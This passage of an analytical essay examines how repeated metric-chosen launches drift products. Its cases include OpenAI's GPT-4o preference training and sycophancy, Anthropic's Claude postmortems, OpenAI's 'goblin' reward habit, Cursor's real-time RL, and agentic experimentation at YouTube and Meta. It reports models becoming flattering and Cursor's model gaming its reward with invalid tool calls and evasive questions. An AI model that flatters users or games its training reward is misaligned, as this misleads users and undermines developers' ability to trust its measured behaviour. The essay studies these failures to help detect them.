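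The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* describes a practice that could have pushed successive updates in the same direction. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to compare, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices showed little improvement in internal tests of science or reasoning. But engineers kept using them in later updates because the model was popular, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make it unsafe.

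If each update made the model a little more flattering, this would be the same process by which choosing launches on one metric gradually changes another quality. However, none of these accounts includes measurements of sycophancy for successive versions, and the warnings suggest that staff foresaw some of the risk.

### User return as a measure of success

By April 2025, the share of people who came back to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. A spokeswoman told the Times that the company pays attention to it because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People often do return to a chatbot because it is useful, but they also return because it flatters them.

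OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This correlation is across users, not across changes to the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o and better at recognizing signs of mental illness. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that Altman also called for "better use of user signals", which Futurism took to mean more engagement even if it made the chatbot more sycophantic. The phrase doesn't specify which signals OpenAI would use or how. But the company now has a sycophancy test,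 a guardrail metric that it lacked in April.

### Overlapping changes at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published two accounts of several problems that users experienced as one. In September 2025, *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three infrastructure faults. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. After engineers made a routine change later that month to how they spread traffic between servers, the share rose to 16% at the worst hour. The other two faults had appeared a few days before that change. Engineers exposed one of them when they removed an old workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper problem.

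Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company wrote that it could not clearly connect the growing number of complaints to particular recent changes. The causes were software faults that nobody had selected for their effect on a metric, so they aren't drift. But in one well-documented interaction, an ordinary traffic change made an existing fault up to 20 times as common.

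The other account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, concerns the company's programming tool and some related products. It lists three changes:

| Change | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Users disliked a deliberate trade of quality for speed |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | A fault deleted it repeatedly instead of once |
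| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Together the changes looked like one broad, inconsistent decline, although the word limits began after the other two problems had ended. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion fault harder for engineers to reproduce.

The word limits are the most relevant of the three. They limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop.

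Anthropic says the limits did harm "in combination with other prompt changes". The published result doesn't show how the limits would have performed without those changes, so the earlier tests may just have been too narrow. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to this prompt and to keep measuring the effect of each line. This resembles Instagram's re-tests of live ranking terms but can be done without users.

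### A habit that outlived its cause

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slower change. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. A single use of the word in a metaphor was harmless, and the increase didn't look alarming at the time. The increase grew with later models until employees and users noticed.

OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other answers to the same problem.

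The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to answers that didn't use that personality. OpenAI had also reused answers from its models as training examples, which probably reinforced the habit. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

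OpenAI's evidence in this case points mainly to one reward, although OpenAI introduces the case by saying that "model behavior is shaped by many small incentives". The case is better evidence that switching off a training change may not undo its effects, because a habit learned in training, unlike a ranking weight, can pass to the next model through its training data.

### What differs between a feed and a chatbot

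OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, compared with the 4,781 changes Google made to Search in 2023. But each update contains many adjustments, so there are far more separate choices than launches. Because the adjustments are combined before the final tests, reviewers can examine them together, which few feed teams can do.

Some models change much more often. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding model that the software company Cursor trains on users' responses. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, or up to about 1,750 a year. In A/B tests, this training raised the share of the model's edits that users kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

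Cursor checks each version for significant regressions before release, but small losses could still add up. If each of 1,750 versions made some untested quality 0.01% worse, that quality would be 16% worse after a year. Cursor has already caught two unwanted behaviors. The model learned to make invalid requests to its tools on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded those examples instead of penalizing them. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the model was making edits less often, and changed the reward.

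A chatbot is easier to compare with its own past than a feed is. A company can keep an old model and ask it the same questions as the new one, as often as it likes. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering, and each of six updates raises that share by half a percentage point. With 10,000 questions per version, each update's effect is only a little over one standard error, so a test would usually miss it. But between the original model and the latest one, the increase is 3 points, which is more than six standard errors.

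This works only if someone has thought to measure flattery and can recognize it reliably, which is harder to automate than counting clicks. Fixed questions also don't test how a model behaves after weeks of conversation with one person, or how that person changes. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could get worse in long conversations. Sigerson and colleagues think that judging a model or system prompt from a week of use may raise the same long-run problem as a ranking change.

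One training change can also affect everything a model does. A new comment weight on Facebook changes the order of posts in a known way, but the Nerdy reward changed answers it was not meant to affect. Ranking formulas can also have unexpected effects, as the extreme scores in Facebook's feed show. Still, an engineer can read a formula line by line, whereas a trained model has no list of terms that would reveal a preference for flattery or goblins.

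### AI agents at YouTube

Language models also help to change the rankings of older products. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe a system at YouTube that uses Google's Gemini models to improve video recommendations. It has two AI agents, meaning programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps:

1. The offline agent proposes changes, writes the code, trains models and scores them on past data.
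2. The online agent chooses the most promising candidates, assigns live traffic to them, collects the results and ends experiments that look unpromising.

Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. The system runs roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when engineers do the work. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, not counting the computing needed to train and run the models being tested.

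Some of the changes are technical, such as a different method of training. Others alter the reward that defines the ranking model's objective, which makes them much more relevant to drift. An agent analysed records of user behaviour and added a signal for whether someone was actively engaging with the site. This raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for the affected page by 0.17%. In another case, an agent took two weeks to find reward settings that improved both metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months. On average, the agents' changes did better than 64% of the page's recent manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric.

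The agents' instructions list the online metrics "in order of importance", but the published version gives no exchange rates between them. The language model therefore has to judge how much of one metric to give up for another, and its judgment could vary from day to day. If it does, a series of approved trades can leave every metric lower.

The instructions also contain guardrails, such as a 1% limit on the increase in one metric. If this limit applies to each experiment separately, 100 launches that each raise the metric by 0.05% would all comply and together raise it by about 5%. The engineers who review the results could prevent this only if someone shows them the total increase.

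### Agents at Meta and elsewhere

*Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that develops the models behind Meta's advertising. The agent proposes ideas, trains models and repairs failed runs over days or weeks. Engineers approve its plan and computing budget beforehand, and people make the final decision on launches. Meta reports that three engineers proposed improvements for eight models, work that would once have taken 16 people, and that early users made five proposals in the time one used to take. It also says that the agent doubled average accuracy across six models, but doesn't explain how it measured this.

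*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a related Meta system in which an engineer can stop or change the work at the end of every stage. The published gains come from offline tests. On one experimental model, the agent reduced prediction error by 0.44% to 2.56%. Reviewers accepted the agent's proposals much more often than the engineers' own, citing better statistics and clearer reports of failed ideas.

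Two of the system's failures also occur in experiments run by people. The agent sometimes promoted a change after one lucky training run, a form of the winner's curse, so Meta added a rule that uncertain runs must be repeated. Gains also sometimes disappeared because someone else had updated the baseline in the meantime. Comparing candidates with a regularly updated baseline reduces this problem, but it doesn't measure how far the baseline has moved.

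Other teams are building similar systems. *Decoding ML Decision* (Yun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents another ranking framework from Meta, in which people state a goal in general terms and agents apply stored expertise to it. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports live tests of strategies that an agent designed. One strategy produced statistically significant gains in four of nine metrics. The estimate for another metric was −0.1%, but the data were also consistent with a loss of more than 1.5%. A rule that blocks only statistically significant harm would let this strategy launch.

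*RecHarness* (2026) reports that agents have low success rates when they choose freely what to try. When fewer ideas work, a larger share of the apparent successes are flukes. If only one idea in fifty works, that share is about 60%, compared with 22% in the earlier example.

### What ten times as many launches would do

In the running example, a thousand launches chosen on a target metric lower an unwatched quality by about 5.5%, once the effects compound. The same formula gives very different results for ten thousand launches, depending on what kind of launches they are:

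| Launches | Change in the unwatched quality | Change in the target metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, as before | −5.5% | +33% |
| 10,000 of the same kind | −43% | Almost 17 times its starting value |
| 10,000, each tested on a tenth as many users | −21% | More than 3 times its starting value |
| 10,000, with effects a tenth as large | −0.8% | +4% |

A real metric is unlikely to rise seventeenfold, because teams would run out of large improvements first. If the effects are only a tenth as large, the tests barely distinguish real gains from chance, so the company launches changes almost at random. The drift is then smaller than with a thousand ordinary launches. However many changes the company launches, each additional 1% on the target still lowers quality by about 0.2%.

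The evidence on the size of agents' changes is mixed. YouTube's published launches were at least as large as typical manual ones, but Wang and colleagues chose which to report. They also found that the agent mostly proposed tiny adjustments when it was not instructed to innovate. *AutoRSE* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents 12 hours to improve a good recommendation algorithm, found that most of their gains came from engineering refinements and that new ideas were rare. Such refinements may have little to do with content quality, in which case the correlation r in the formula would be close to zero. A new reward is more likely to affect quality.

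The speed of launches matters even if the total number of useful changes stays the same. A company that measures a holdout every quarter might have 250 launches between checks, and quality would fall by about 1.4% in that time. With 2,500 launches of the same kind, it would fall by about 13%.

Agents may also make side effects less likely to cancel out. Gao and colleagues report that their system did best when it applied a technique that had worked on one model to similar models. If the technique has the same side effect on each model, that effect adds up with each launch.

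### When agents could make re-testing cheap

The same tools could help a company find drift. Keeping old code working may take more resources than any other part of a holdout, and agents could take over much of that work. Meta's system can already retrain a baseline model on recent data, which would keep an old version from looking bad just because its training data is old. YouTube's agents keep a journal of past changes and their results, so they could remove old changes one at a time and measure the effect of each removal. Wang and colleagues put the engineering time for an agent's experiment at zero hours.

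Agents can't create more users, however, so a live re-test needs as much traffic as before. Re-testing would become much easier mainly where a company can use stored data, for example by scoring today's posts with both the current ranking and last year's, or by asking two chatbots the same questions. An agent could run these comparisons every night and send the posts or answers that differ most to a reviewer. Neither YouTube nor Meta describes using its agents this way.

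The choice of metrics still matters, because re-testing old launches only on the target metric would increase the loss of quality, as it did in the earlier example. An agent can include quality in its comparisons only after someone has decided which qualities matter and found a way to measure them. OpenAI had not yet done this for sycophancy when it launched HH.
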